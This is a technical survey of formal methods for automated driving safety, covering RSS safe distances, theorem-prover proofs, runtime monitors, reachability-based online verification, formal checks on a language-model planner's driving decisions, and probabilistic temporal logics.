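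During the response time, the ego vehicle covers at most v_r t + a t²/2 and reaches the speed v_r + a t. It then needs up to (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) to stop. The car ahead, at speed v_f, covers at least v_f²/(2 b_max). The safe distance is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative:

d_min = max(0, v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)).

The proof that the cars do not collide before both have stopped assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Under this assumption, after the cars reach the same speed, the car ahead is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

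The table starts from two cars at 30 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| exact sensing | 83.2 m |
| response time of 0.8 s | 99.9 m |
| ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 41.8 m |
| front car's speed may be overread by 1 m/s and the gap by 1 m | 87.8 m, as measured |
| ego vehicle's own speed may be underread by 1 m/s | 91.7 m |

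In the fourth row, a front car measured at 30 m/s may be travelling at 29 m/s, which raises the safe distance to 86.8 m, and the possible error in the measured gap adds another metre. Noise of this size therefore adds a few metres to the safe distance. The braking limits have a much larger effect, since changing one of them by 2 m/s² halves the distance.

The derivation needs only school physics, but the original contained a small error. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects it and credits Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer who had published the error on LinkedIn, with finding it. Machine checking guards against such errors. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that, along the lane, it prevents collisions and is optimal. The method also compiles the model into Python code for simulation in a way that preserves the proofs.

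Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera to verify a cruise controller, but they took the safe distance as given and assumed that all vehicles brake equally well. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, drops the braking assumption and proves the safe distance in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover with a large library of mathematics. In his model, the front car brakes as hard as it can from the start, while the ego vehicle holds its speed during its reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can. He divides the possible outcomes into five cases.

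| Where the ego vehicle stops | Result |
|---|---|
| short of the front car's initial position | no collision |
| at or beyond the point where the front car stops | collision |
| in between, and it has already reached the front car when its reaction time ends | collision |
| in between, and short of the front car's position when the reaction time ends | no collision |
| in between, and neither of the last two conditions holds | depends on whether the cars touch while both are braking |

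The last row matters when the ego vehicle has the better brakes. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, while the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². A 7 m gap exceeds the difference between their stopping distances, which are 56.25 m and 50 m, but the cars would still collide because the ego vehicle would gain 12.5 m on the other car in the 2.5 seconds both take to slow to 10 m/s. RSS excludes this case by assuming b_min < b_max, so a developer who raises b_min for a car with good brakes has to check that this assumption still holds.

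Rizaldi's checker is sound, meaning that it approves only gaps that avoid a collision in the model, and complete, meaning that it approves every such gap. A second version takes an interval for each position, speed, braking strength and reaction time. If it approves, no collision happens for any values inside the intervals. Rizaldi built it to control rounding errors in computer arithmetic, but the theorem applies equally to measurement errors with a known bound. This version is sound but not complete, because it can reject a safe gap when the intervals are too wide.

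He also ran the checker on recorded traffic data, with the ego vehicle at 13.7 m/s, another car 20.4 m ahead at 11.8 m/s, and a reaction time of one second. The gap passed the check, and by the model's equations the ego vehicle stops about 4.8 m short of the other car.

### What RSS assumes about drivers and sensors

RSS adds rules of conduct to the distance formula. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. Each car must then make a proper response, which depends on which gap became too short last. If it was the gap along the road, the car behind must brake. If it was the sideways gap, both cars must stop drifting towards each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collisions occur if every road user responds properly. The proof treats cars in pairs, so the ego vehicle can work out its response to each neighbour separately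 and obey the strictest of the resulting limits.

The rules aim to keep the ego vehicle from causing accidents, since it cannot always avoid being in one. A car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane cannot protect itself if the others steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car that refused to enter such positions would have to stay parked.

The same reasoning covers road that the sensors cannot see. The ego vehicle must assume that a hidden road user could be anywhere out of view and moving at any speed, except where that would be unreasonable. It may assume that a car behind a building keeps to a speed limit, and that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. If that driver swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the ego vehicle may be unable to stop, and RSS then does not hold it responsible. To rule out this crash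 at 30 m/s, it would have to stay about 45 m behind the car ahead, even if it could brake at 10 m/s², a gap that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal motorway driving.

They want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what one driver may assume about another. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model has to address in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how long a driver takes to respond. It does not set their numerical values.

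Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich objects that RSS relies on other road users behaving sensibly. The objection is strongest for sideways danger. When another car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, the proof holds only if that car stops drifting. If it doesn't, RSS requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action only where it can do so without causing another accident. The group's method, set-based prediction, checks a plan against every movement other road users could make within stated limits.

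Defenders of RSS reply that every usable method needs some such limit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports RSS on this point and notes that Althoff and colleagues also exclude behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame. Both sides therefore make assumptions about other drivers but disagree about how much to assume. A developer can settle this only by stating the assumptions and comparing them with real traffic.

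RSS handles sensing errors separately from its collision proofs, which assume that the positions and speeds of visible cars are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to make dangerous sensing errors rare through redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. Their target is at most one death in 10⁹ hours of driving, which they consider a thousand times better than human drivers. Testing for that rate directly would take about 10⁹ hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, but with redundancy they expect to need only about 10⁵ hours of recorded data.

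The saving comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of two subsystems misses an important object in one hour out of 10⁵, and the misses are independent, both do so in one hour out of 10¹⁰. But fog or low sun can degrade several sensors at once. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both subsystems, the joint rate rises to about one in 10⁷, a hundred times worse than the target. Other researchers have tried to bring perception into the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, includes in its reading list a variant named PURSS that is meant to account for the uncertainty of machine-learned perception.

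### Overtaking rules and lane changes

A safe distance also gives precise meaning to vaguer traffic rules. The German road traffic code says that a driver who pulls out to overtake must not endanger road users behind, must return to the right as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the road user being overtaken. On the advice of legal experts, Rizaldi interprets all three in terms of safe distance and writes them in LTL:

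| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| do not endanger following traffic | G(begin-overtaking → sd-rear) |
| return as soon as possible | G(merging ↔ safe-to-return) |
| do not obstruct the overtaken vehicle | G(finish-overtaking → sd-rear) |

Here sd-rear means the ego vehicle leaves a safe distance to the vehicle behind it in the lane it is entering. Rizaldi admits other readings are possible, since a driver could also endanger people by throwing litter from the car, but he considers only motion.

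To evaluate the formulas, software must detect when overtaking begins. Rizaldi represents the car as a rectangle and each lane boundary as a chain of straight segments. Overtaking begins when the rectangle touches the boundary between the lanes, and he proves in Isabelle/HOL that the test for this intersection is correct. The resulting monitor can check a plan from any planner. But it depends on the map and the car's estimated position, so a sideways error of half a metre changes when the rectangle touches the boundary.

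Hilscher, Linker, Olderog and Ravn introduced multi-lane spatial logic in 2011 as a more abstract way to reason about lane changes. It leaves out the equations of motion and describes which stretch of which lane each car occupies. A car's reservation is the space it takes up, including its braking distance. A claim works much like a turn signal, marking space in a neighbouring lane that the car plans to move into. The safety rule is that no two cars' reservations ever overlap.

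In their lane-change controller, a car first places a claim. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws it. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, holds space in both lanes while it moves across, and then gives up the old lane. The proof shows that each step keeps the reservations from overlapping, provided every car keeps its distance within its lane. The proof covers any number of cars, which a search through all arrangements could not do.

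One version of the controller assumes that each car knows its neighbours' exact braking distances. Another relies only on the size of the neighbouring cars, which is closer to what sensors can measure. Neither version protects against a car that the detector misses.

### A lane-change module from industry

These proofs concern models that researchers designed with a proof in mind. In *On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2020), Selvaraj, a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology and the self-driving software company Zenuity, instead worked with Ahrendt and Fabian on existing software. This MATLAB software managed the stages of a lane change, receiving requests from a strategic planner and sending commands to a path planner.

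Earlier work on the module had found a dangerous defect in which the car could sometimes signal right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left once the right lane was clear. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote the requirement that a car always changes lane to the side it has indicated, and tested it with three tools.

- Supremica, a tool for systems with discrete events, searched a model with about 1.5 million reachable states in less than a second. It confirmed the violation and returned a sequence of 43 events that leads to it.
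- TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker, confirmed the violation with a trace of five steps, from a translation 250 lines long.
- SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language with built-in proof tools, gave no clear answer. It failed to prove some conditions, but this could mean either that the code was wrong or that the tool needed more detailed annotations.

In SPARK, the team wrote the code first and added the conditions afterwards, which they judged to be the wrong order. They also translated the MATLAB code by hand for all three tools, so a translation error could have hidden a defect or created one. Selvaraj's thesis therefore also explores ways to learn a model automatically from the code. This work does not cover sensing or path planning, because the three formalisms describe discrete steps and those components involve continuous motion and chance.

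Mistakes in a model can be more dangerous than a failed proof. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns that subtle modelling errors can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe, and gives methods for finding them. In the lorry example, an engineer could easily make such an error by adding the condition d ≥ 0 to the motion step, next to the condition that speed never drops below zero. The model would then contain no collisions, and KeYmaera X would correctly prove, for that model, that a car that never brakes is safe.

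### Checking the model during the drive

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, turns a verified model into a runtime monitor and proves the monitor correct. The monitor checks during the drive whether the car and its surroundings still behave as the model allows. In the lorry example, it would take two successive readings and check that the reported distance and speed changed as the equations permit, and that the controller accelerated only when the test allowed it. If a check fails, the car switches to a fallback such as full braking. Other researchers have put the same kind of monitor around a neural network controller.

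The monitor checks only sensor readings. It would detect a sudden jump in them, but if a sensor always reports the lorry 2 m too far away, the reported distance still shrinks at the right rate and every check passes. Mitsch and Platzer later extended the method to states that the car cannot measure exactly. The extended monitor checks whether any true values within a stated error bound could explain the readings, which adds the assumption that the bound is correct.

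*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this approach to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system used on real vehicles. Ishii studied the component that steers the car along a planned path. Its control laws were too complicated for KeYmaera X, so he adapted a simpler model by Bohrer and colleagues, in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain limits. He proved in KeYmaera X that the car stays within a tolerance ε of an arc to the next target point and arrives at the right speed. He also proved that the car can always reach the target if no other target intervenes.

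He then ran Autoware through 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which models vehicle physics in detail. He cut the recordings from each simulator into about 2,000 to 2,800 short stretches, and a script checked whether Autoware had stayed within the model's limits in each stretch. The table gives the results for tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

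| Outcome for a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| did not meet the proof's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| stayed within the model and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| left the model but still reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| left the model and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| stayed within the model but missed the target | 0% | 0% |

The last row was zero at every tolerance Ishii tried, as the theorem predicts. The proof's guarantee therefore applied to about four stretches in five. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, that share fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. These shares exclude tasks that produced no recording because planning or control failed (7 in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM).

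Ishii ran the checks after the drives, although he thinks they are fast enough to run on board. The theorem concerns path-following and does not cover other vehicles. The script also takes the car's position from the controller's input, so a localisation error would shift the car and its apparent path together without violating any condition.

According to CORDIS's *Correct-by-construction solution for autonomous driving*, the European Research Council's CertiLane project aims to produce an automatic lane-change planner and controller with machine-checkable evidence, explicit operating assumptions and runtime monitors. The project also aims to test them in a simulator, then on a scaled roadway, and finally on an instrumented vehicle.

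## Checking every plan against all possible traffic movements

The proofs in the previous section cover one controller or one driving rule in every situation that the model allows. In online verification, software on board tries to prove each new plan safe just before the car drives it. The car follows the plan if the proof succeeds and otherwise stays on the last plan that passed. Because the proof concerns only the plan, the car can plan by any method, including software that nobody could verify in advance, such as a neural network.

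In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) check plans during the drive because every traffic situation is different and engineers cannot work through all of them beforehand.

### Everywhere a vehicle could be

A reachable set contains every state a vehicle could be in at a given time, for all the starting states, disturbances and driver inputs that the model allows. An occupancy set is the area the vehicle's body could cover in those states. The software splits the next few seconds into short intervals, 10 milliseconds long in the 2014 work. For each interval, it computes occupancy sets for the ego vehicle and all other road users. The plan is safe if, in every interval, the ego vehicle's set stays on the road and doesn't touch another set.

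The ego vehicle needs its own reachable set because it never follows its plan exactly. Its controller steers and accelerates according to the difference between planned and measured position, so measurement noise affects the car's motion. Althoff and Dolan allow any pattern of noise within fixed bounds of 6 cm for position, 0.15 degrees for heading and 6 cm/s for speed. The car's equations of motion are nonlinear, so the software replaces them with linear approximations in each time interval and adds a bound on the resulting error. The computed set is slightly too large, but it contains every state the model can reach.

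The bounds for position and heading are three standard deviations of the manufacturer's specified noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one reading in 370 falls outside such a bound, or one every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. Althoff and Dolan note that with such bounds, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

For other road users the software knows neither the plan nor the condition of the tyres. Althoff and Dolan therefore model each one as a moving point with five limits:

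- It stops accelerating at a speed cap, which can lie above the legal limit.
- It does not reverse in its lane.
- Above a certain speed, engine power limits its acceleration.
- Its total acceleration never exceeds what the tyres can transmit.
- It stays on the road and enters another lane only if traffic there runs in the same direction.

The engine and tyre limits come from physics, and the others come from traffic law. Leaving out a limit can only make the sets larger, so the ego vehicle becomes more cautious and the proof remains valid.

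No simple formula gives the exact occupancy set under all five limits, so the software computes two overestimates. One allows any sideways movement within the lane and finds how far forward and back the vehicle could be. The other ignores the speed limits and uses the maximum acceleration a that the tyres allow. After t seconds, the vehicle must lie within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. Each overestimate contains the true set, so their overlap does too.

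### How sensing errors widen the predicted area

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to change lanes behind a car that it measures at position 0 with a speed of 30 m/s. That car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 10 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. The car's speed is capped at 43 m/s, a fifth above a limit of 130 km/h, but it cannot reach that cap within five seconds. With exact sensing, the front of its reachable area after t seconds is at 30t + t², and the back is at 30t − 5t² until the car stops.

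If the measured position can be wrong by 1 m and the speed by 1 m/s, the front moves to 1 + 31t + t² and the back to −1 + 29t − 5t², again until the car stops.

| Time | Exact sensing | With sensing error | Length of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 to 31 m | 23 to 33 m | grows from 6 to 10 m |
| 3 s | 45 to 99 m | 41 to 103 m | grows from 54 to 62 m |
| 5 s | 45 to 175 m | 41 to 181 m | grows from 130 to 140 m |

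The sensing error adds 4, 8 and 10 m. It accounts for 40% of the area's length after one second but only 7% after five seconds, because by then the other driver's possible choices add far more. The occupancy set is longer than this area by the length of the car.

Sideways errors are more serious. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on each side. If its measured sideways position could be wrong by 1 m, the set of positions it might occupy overlaps the next lane from the start, and every plan to pass it in that lane fails the check.

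Althoff and Dolan tested a double lane change at 7.5 m/s around an obstacle, using a converted Cadillac. They added the obstacle and two other vehicles as virtual objects. The software allowed for errors of 5 m along the road, 1 m sideways and 1 m/s in the speed of these vehicles. When the farther vehicle in the oncoming lane started 110 to 120 m along the road, the sets stayed apart and the plan passed. When it started at 85 to 95 m, the sets overlapped, so the car had to keep to its previous plan and stop behind the obstacle.

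### A way out at every moment

The 2014 check took 4.2 seconds on a laptop to verify a 7.5-second manoeuvre. Althoff and Dolan estimate that a sudden danger, such as a child stepping into the street, requires an answer within about 0.1 seconds. Pek and Althoff's check in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three test situations. It verifies only the first part of the intended plan and attaches an emergency manoeuvre, the fail-safe trajectory, to the end of that part.

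This requires a definition of where an emergency manoeuvre may end. The invariably safe set contains all states from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions forever, under the allowed behaviours of others. The time-to-react is the last moment on the intended plan at which the car is still in this set. In each planning cycle, the software then does the following:

1. It computes the occupancy sets of all other road users, starting from every position and speed that the measurements allow.
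2. It finds the time-to-react on the intended plan.
3. It plans a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment, avoids all the occupancy sets and ends in the invariably safe set, for example at a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If this succeeds, the car drives the first part of the plan with the new fail-safe trajectory in reserve. Otherwise it continues on the previous verified plan and, if necessary, carries out that plan's fail-safe trajectory.

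The safety argument is an induction over the planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it is driving a verified plan, either the next plan passes verification or the current one brings the car to a state in which it can remain safe. The car can leave a fail-safe manoeuvre early and return to normal driving once a new plan passes.

Computing the exact invariably safe set would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set inside it. This set contains the states from which the car can still brake behind the vehicle ahead or swerve into a free lane. With their limits, a car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 28.3 m to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Moving 3.5 m sideways at up to 8 m/s² takes 1.24 seconds including the reaction, during which the car travels 17.2 m. If the next lane is free, the emergency manoeuvre can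 therefore start 11 m later.

Part of the gain in speed comes from a simpler model of the ego vehicle. Althoff and Dolan computed how far noise and disturbances could push the car off its plan. Pek and Althoff plan with equations that leave out disturbances and suggest adding a margin around obstacles to cover the difference.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. The method first computes the area that the ego vehicle can reach without entering another road user's occupancy set. It then divides this area into corridors and optimises a fail-safe trajectory inside one of them.

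A car can have very little time left before it must start a fail-safe manoeuvre. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) computes an upper limit on this time for three simulated scenes by finding the moment after which even a simplified, more agile car could not escape. A search for actual escape trajectories gives a lower figure.

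| Scene | Speed | Upper limit | Latest escape found |
|---|---|---|---|
| stationary obstacle on a rural road | 20 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| left turn at a junction | 7 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| T-junction with three other road users | 14 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

### Legal safety

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues prove a property they call legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A collision can still happen if someone else breaks those rules.

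Koschi arrives at the same standard, which allows for all legal behaviours of other traffic, including emergency braking, full acceleration and abrupt lane changes. Nobody can know what another driver will do, and a prediction of the most likely behaviour misses the unlikely one that leads to a crash. Allowing for everything physically possible would make normal driving impossible, because an oncoming car on a two-lane road could always swerve across the centre line, so no plan to pass it would succeed.

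Drivers often break rules slightly, so the software allows some slack, such as speeds up to 20% above the limit. If measurements show that someone has broken a rule, the software stops assuming that they obey it. For example, once a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, the prediction no longer confines them to pavements and crosswalks. In one version of Althoff and Dolan's scene, the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 seconds. Its predicted area spread across the road, but the ego vehicle could still brake to a standstill before the other vehicle could reach it. This works only if the violation is detected early enough. If an oncoming driver swerves just as the two cars pass, there may be no way to avoid a crash, and the guarantee does not cover that crash.

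Legal safety also gives little protection against rear-end collisions. When the ego vehicle stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the cars following it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. An emergency stop in front of a tailgater can therefore be legally safe and still end in a collision.

In *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Zahn and Althoff describe a case in which legal safety and the passengers' safety conflict. The car ahead brakes continuously while the car behind accelerates, as can happen at the end of a motorway queue. If the ego vehicle slows down to keep its distance from the car in front, the driver behind is at fault for the resulting rear-end crash. The ego vehicle might reduce the harm by driving at a speed halfway between theirs, but it then risks hitting the car in front. If the other cars travel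 at 10 and 30 m/s, this replaces one impact at a speed difference of 20 m/s with two at 10 m/s, which have about half the total crash energy. Pek and colleagues want the ego vehicle to have this option and call on lawmakers to refine the rules.

The law may require more than legal safety does. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, drivers "shall avoid any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic". This duty still applies when another driver makes a mistake, so a court might still rule against a car that was proven legally safe if it could easily have avoided the collision.

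### Road users out of view

The sets described so far start from measured road users, but a lorry or a building can hide others. Koschi places phantom road users at every safety-relevant point on the edge of the observed area. The software predicts their movements along with those of visible road users, and the ego vehicle must avoid both groups. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the result depends on how fast a hidden road user might be moving.

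Suppose a 5 m long ego vehicle has to give way at a junction and plans to cross a 3.5 m lane at 5 m/s. It needs 1.7 seconds to clear the lane. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, a phantom car driving 20% too fast covers 28 m in that time. If a parked lorry leaves only 20 m of the street in view, the ego vehicle must wait or creep forward until it can see further. With a limit of 30 km/h, the phantom car covers only 17 m, so the ego vehicle can cross at once.

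Phantom pedestrians also restrict speed on ordinary streets. Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked van walks at up to 2 m/s, and the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The car is safe if, when the pedestrian appears, it can either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian reaches its path. If the pedestrian needs T seconds to reach the path, this holds at every distance for speeds up to 16(T − 0.3) m/s. With 2 m between the van and the path, T is one second and the car may drive at 40 km/h. With 1 m, T is half a second and the limit falls to about 12 km/h. A one-metre error in the car's estimated sideways position can therefore make the calculated speed limit more than three times too high.

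Like the proofs in the earlier sections, these rely on detection within the observed area. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they enter the field of view. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user. Koschi requires the measured set to contain the true state, and thinks current detection methods mostly meet this requirement.

A car that goes undetected has no occupancy set, and detecting a car late can be just as harmful. In Koschi's T-junction scene, a half-second delay would use up all the time available to react, and the ego vehicle would travel 7 m in that half second.

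### Does worst-case prediction make cars too timid?

Even with perfect sensors, the predicted area in the lane-change example is 130 m long after five seconds. Few five-second plans can avoid such areas in dense traffic, and Pek and Althoff acknowledge that a worst-case check alone may often leave the car without a safe plan.

One remedy for overly cautious driving is to intervene as late as possible. A car can begin a five-second lane change without proving the whole manoeuvre safe against every movement of the other cars, provided it will still have a way out when the next plan is due. By then, new measurements will have replaced the old sets of possible movements with much smaller ones. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports that tests on recorded traffic showed no overly cautious driving. But intervening at the last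 possible moment leaves no time to spare, so the car depends more on prompt detection.

Traffic rules shrink the sets further by excluding illegal movements. Designers can also assume that other drivers restrain themselves more than the law requires. In the lane-change method of Pek, Zahn and Althoff, a parameter between 0 and 1 sets the largest fraction of its available acceleration that a following car is assumed to use. A lower value makes more gaps available to the ego vehicle, but the proof then doesn't cover a driver who accelerates harder than assumed to close the gap.

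Software can often repair a plan that breaks a traffic rule instead of starting again. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds the latest point on the plan from which the car can still obey the rule, and keeps everything before it. Suppose the plan is to roll through a stop sign at 10 m/s. With braking at 4 m/s², the car can still stop if it starts braking 12.5 m before the line, so the software changes the plan only after that point. A logic solver selects which part of the rule to satisfy, and the software uses reachable sets to check whether a suitable path exists. If none does, the car can fall back on a fail-safe trajectory. The repair is based on the most likely movements of other road users, so it improves compliance with the rules but does not replace the worst-case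 check.

### Checking the decisions of a language model

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies these checks to a planner with no guarantees of its own. The software describes the traffic scene in words and prompts a large language model for a ranked list of three decisions, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". It translates each decision into a formula in linear temporal logic. "Decelerate", for instance, means that the acceleration always stays below −0.2 m/s². The software can also add formulas for traffic rules. It then computes the states the car could reach while satisfying all the formulas and avoiding the areas other vehicles are predicted to occupy. If the car has no reachable states at any step, the software rejects the decision and tries the next. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

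An empty set proves that the car cannot carry out the decision safely. A set that stays non-empty is weaker evidence that it can, because the calculation overestimates what the car can reach, so the guarantee still depends on the fail-safe trajectory.

In one urban scene, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model GPT-4o's top two suggestions, accelerating into the right lane and then moving there at constant speed, would both have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead. Its last suggestion, slowing down in the same lane, passed the collision check but failed once Lin and colleagues added the German traffic rules, because the car was already too close to the vehicle in front to restore a safe distance without braking hard.

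On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three suggestions passed the safety check in 99.8% of cases on average, although this test used the recorded movements of other vehicles instead of worst-case sets. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision on average, a small model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all twelve possible combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for the model's answer. The language model helps choose among safe actions, for example to match a driving style the user has asked for, but it makes decisions much slower.

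Lin and colleagues also compared the system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal checks, in a motorway simulator. The table shows the results for four lanes of dense traffic, with 30 runs per method. "Likely" means the software assumed other cars would keep their speed, and "worst case" means it used occupancy sets.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Steps with a fail-safe action |
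|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | none available |
| SANDRA, likely | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SANDRA, likely, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, worst case | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, worst case, with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

With worst-case prediction, the ego vehicle travelled about 7% less distance than with DiLu, and adding the traffic rules increased the loss to 26%. Part of that loss comes from the test setup, since most runs began with the ego vehicle closer to the car ahead than the rules allow, so it had to brake first. Its braking is clearer evidence of caution. With worst-case sets but without the traffic rules enforced, it complied with the rule against abrupt braking in only 14.3 of 30 steps on average.

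The 30 runs repeat ten starting situations three times each, so a 100% success rate is weak evidence about rare events. The simulator also supplied the positions and speeds of the other cars, so no run tested the system with noisy measurements or an undetected vehicle.

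## Controllers that accept a stated probability of error

The worst-case checks in the previous section need a limit that the measurement error never exceeds. Many sensor errors roughly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which has no such limit, so even Althoff and Dolan's bounds of three standard deviations hold only with a certain probability.

Jha and Raman point out in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Autonomous Vehicle Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2016) that any plain true-or-false rule has a nonzero probability of failing under Gaussian noise. A chance constraint instead requires a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a risk the engineer chooses, such as 1 in 1,000.

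In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe verification of systems with random behaviour as computing or bounding the probability that the system meets its specification, and synthesis as finding the controller that maximises this probability. The controllers described below have a slightly different aim, which is to keep the risk under ε and, within that limit, drive as quickly or smoothly as possible.

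### From a bell curve to a safety margin

In the lane change from the first section, the true gap must be at least 30 m. Suppose the error in the measured gap is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. If the software measures 33 m, the true gap is too short only if the measurement is more than 3 m (three standard deviations) too high. The probability of an error above z standard deviations is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it equals 1 in 1,000 at z = 3.09. The probabilistic rule "the gap is at least 30 m with probability 0.999" is therefore equivalent to the ordinary rule "the measured gap is at least 33.1 m".

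| Permitted risk at one instant | Margin for a standard deviation of 1 m |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.6 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 m |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4.1 m |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.8 m |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.0 m |

Extra safety is cheap under this model. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion only doubles the margin.

Often the uncertain quantities multiply the car's own position. The software may represent the edge of an obstacle as a line, with the car on the safe side if a·x + b ≤ 0. Here x is the car's position, b is a known number, and the coefficients a come from noisy measurements. If the software misjudges the angle of a wall, the resulting position error grows along the wall. Let a be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coefficient varies and how they vary together. The chance constraint then becomes an ordinary one in three steps:

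1. For a fixed x, a·x + b is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean μ·x + b and variance xᵀΣx.
2. It is at or below zero with probability 1 − ε or more exactly when its mean is at least z standard deviations below zero, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).
3. So P(a·x + b ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε is equivalent to μ·x + b + z√(xᵀΣx) ≤ 0.

The square-root term is the margin, and it depends on the car's position. If ε is at most one half, z is not negative and the constraint is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted positions is also permitted. Solvers handle these constraints, called second-order cone constraints, efficiently and reliably.

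### Probabilities inside temporal logic

*Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2016) builds a specification language on this result. In Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL), each inequality of an STL formula becomes a chance constraint with its own ε, and the operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these constraints as they do in STL. The distributions in the constraints come from statistical models that the software updates with every sensor reading, so the constraints change during the drive.

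Jha and Raman developed a very similar language, Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic (C2TL), at the same time. Jha, Raman, Sadigh and colleagues (2018) extend it in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*. They attach probabilities to conditions at single instants rather than to the temporal operators, because a sensor reading describes one instant and the order of the car's tasks is not uncertain.

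In C2TL, an obstacle is a shape with straight edges, and the car avoids it by staying on the outer side of at least one edge. The translation chooses an edge with zero-or-one variables, as in the mixed-integer programs for STL. It then divides the permitted risk among the remaining inequalities and turns each into a cone constraint. The 2018 paper proves that any solution of the resulting constraints satisfies the original formula. The corresponding theorem in the 2016 paper states the implication backwards, which would not guarantee safety.

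Negation needs care in both languages. For example, the rule that the car slows down if a pedestrian is on the road is written in logic as "no pedestrian is on the road, or the car slows down". With a threshold of 99.9%, "no pedestrian" could mean that the probability of a pedestrian is below 99.9%, which would let the car keep its speed when a pedestrian is 99% likely. It could also mean that the road is free of pedestrians with probability at least 99.9%, as a safety engineer would want. C2TL has a symbol for each meaning, while PrSTL has only the second, more cautious one. A PrSTL statement and its negation can therefore both be false, as they are here when the probability of a pedestrian is 60%.

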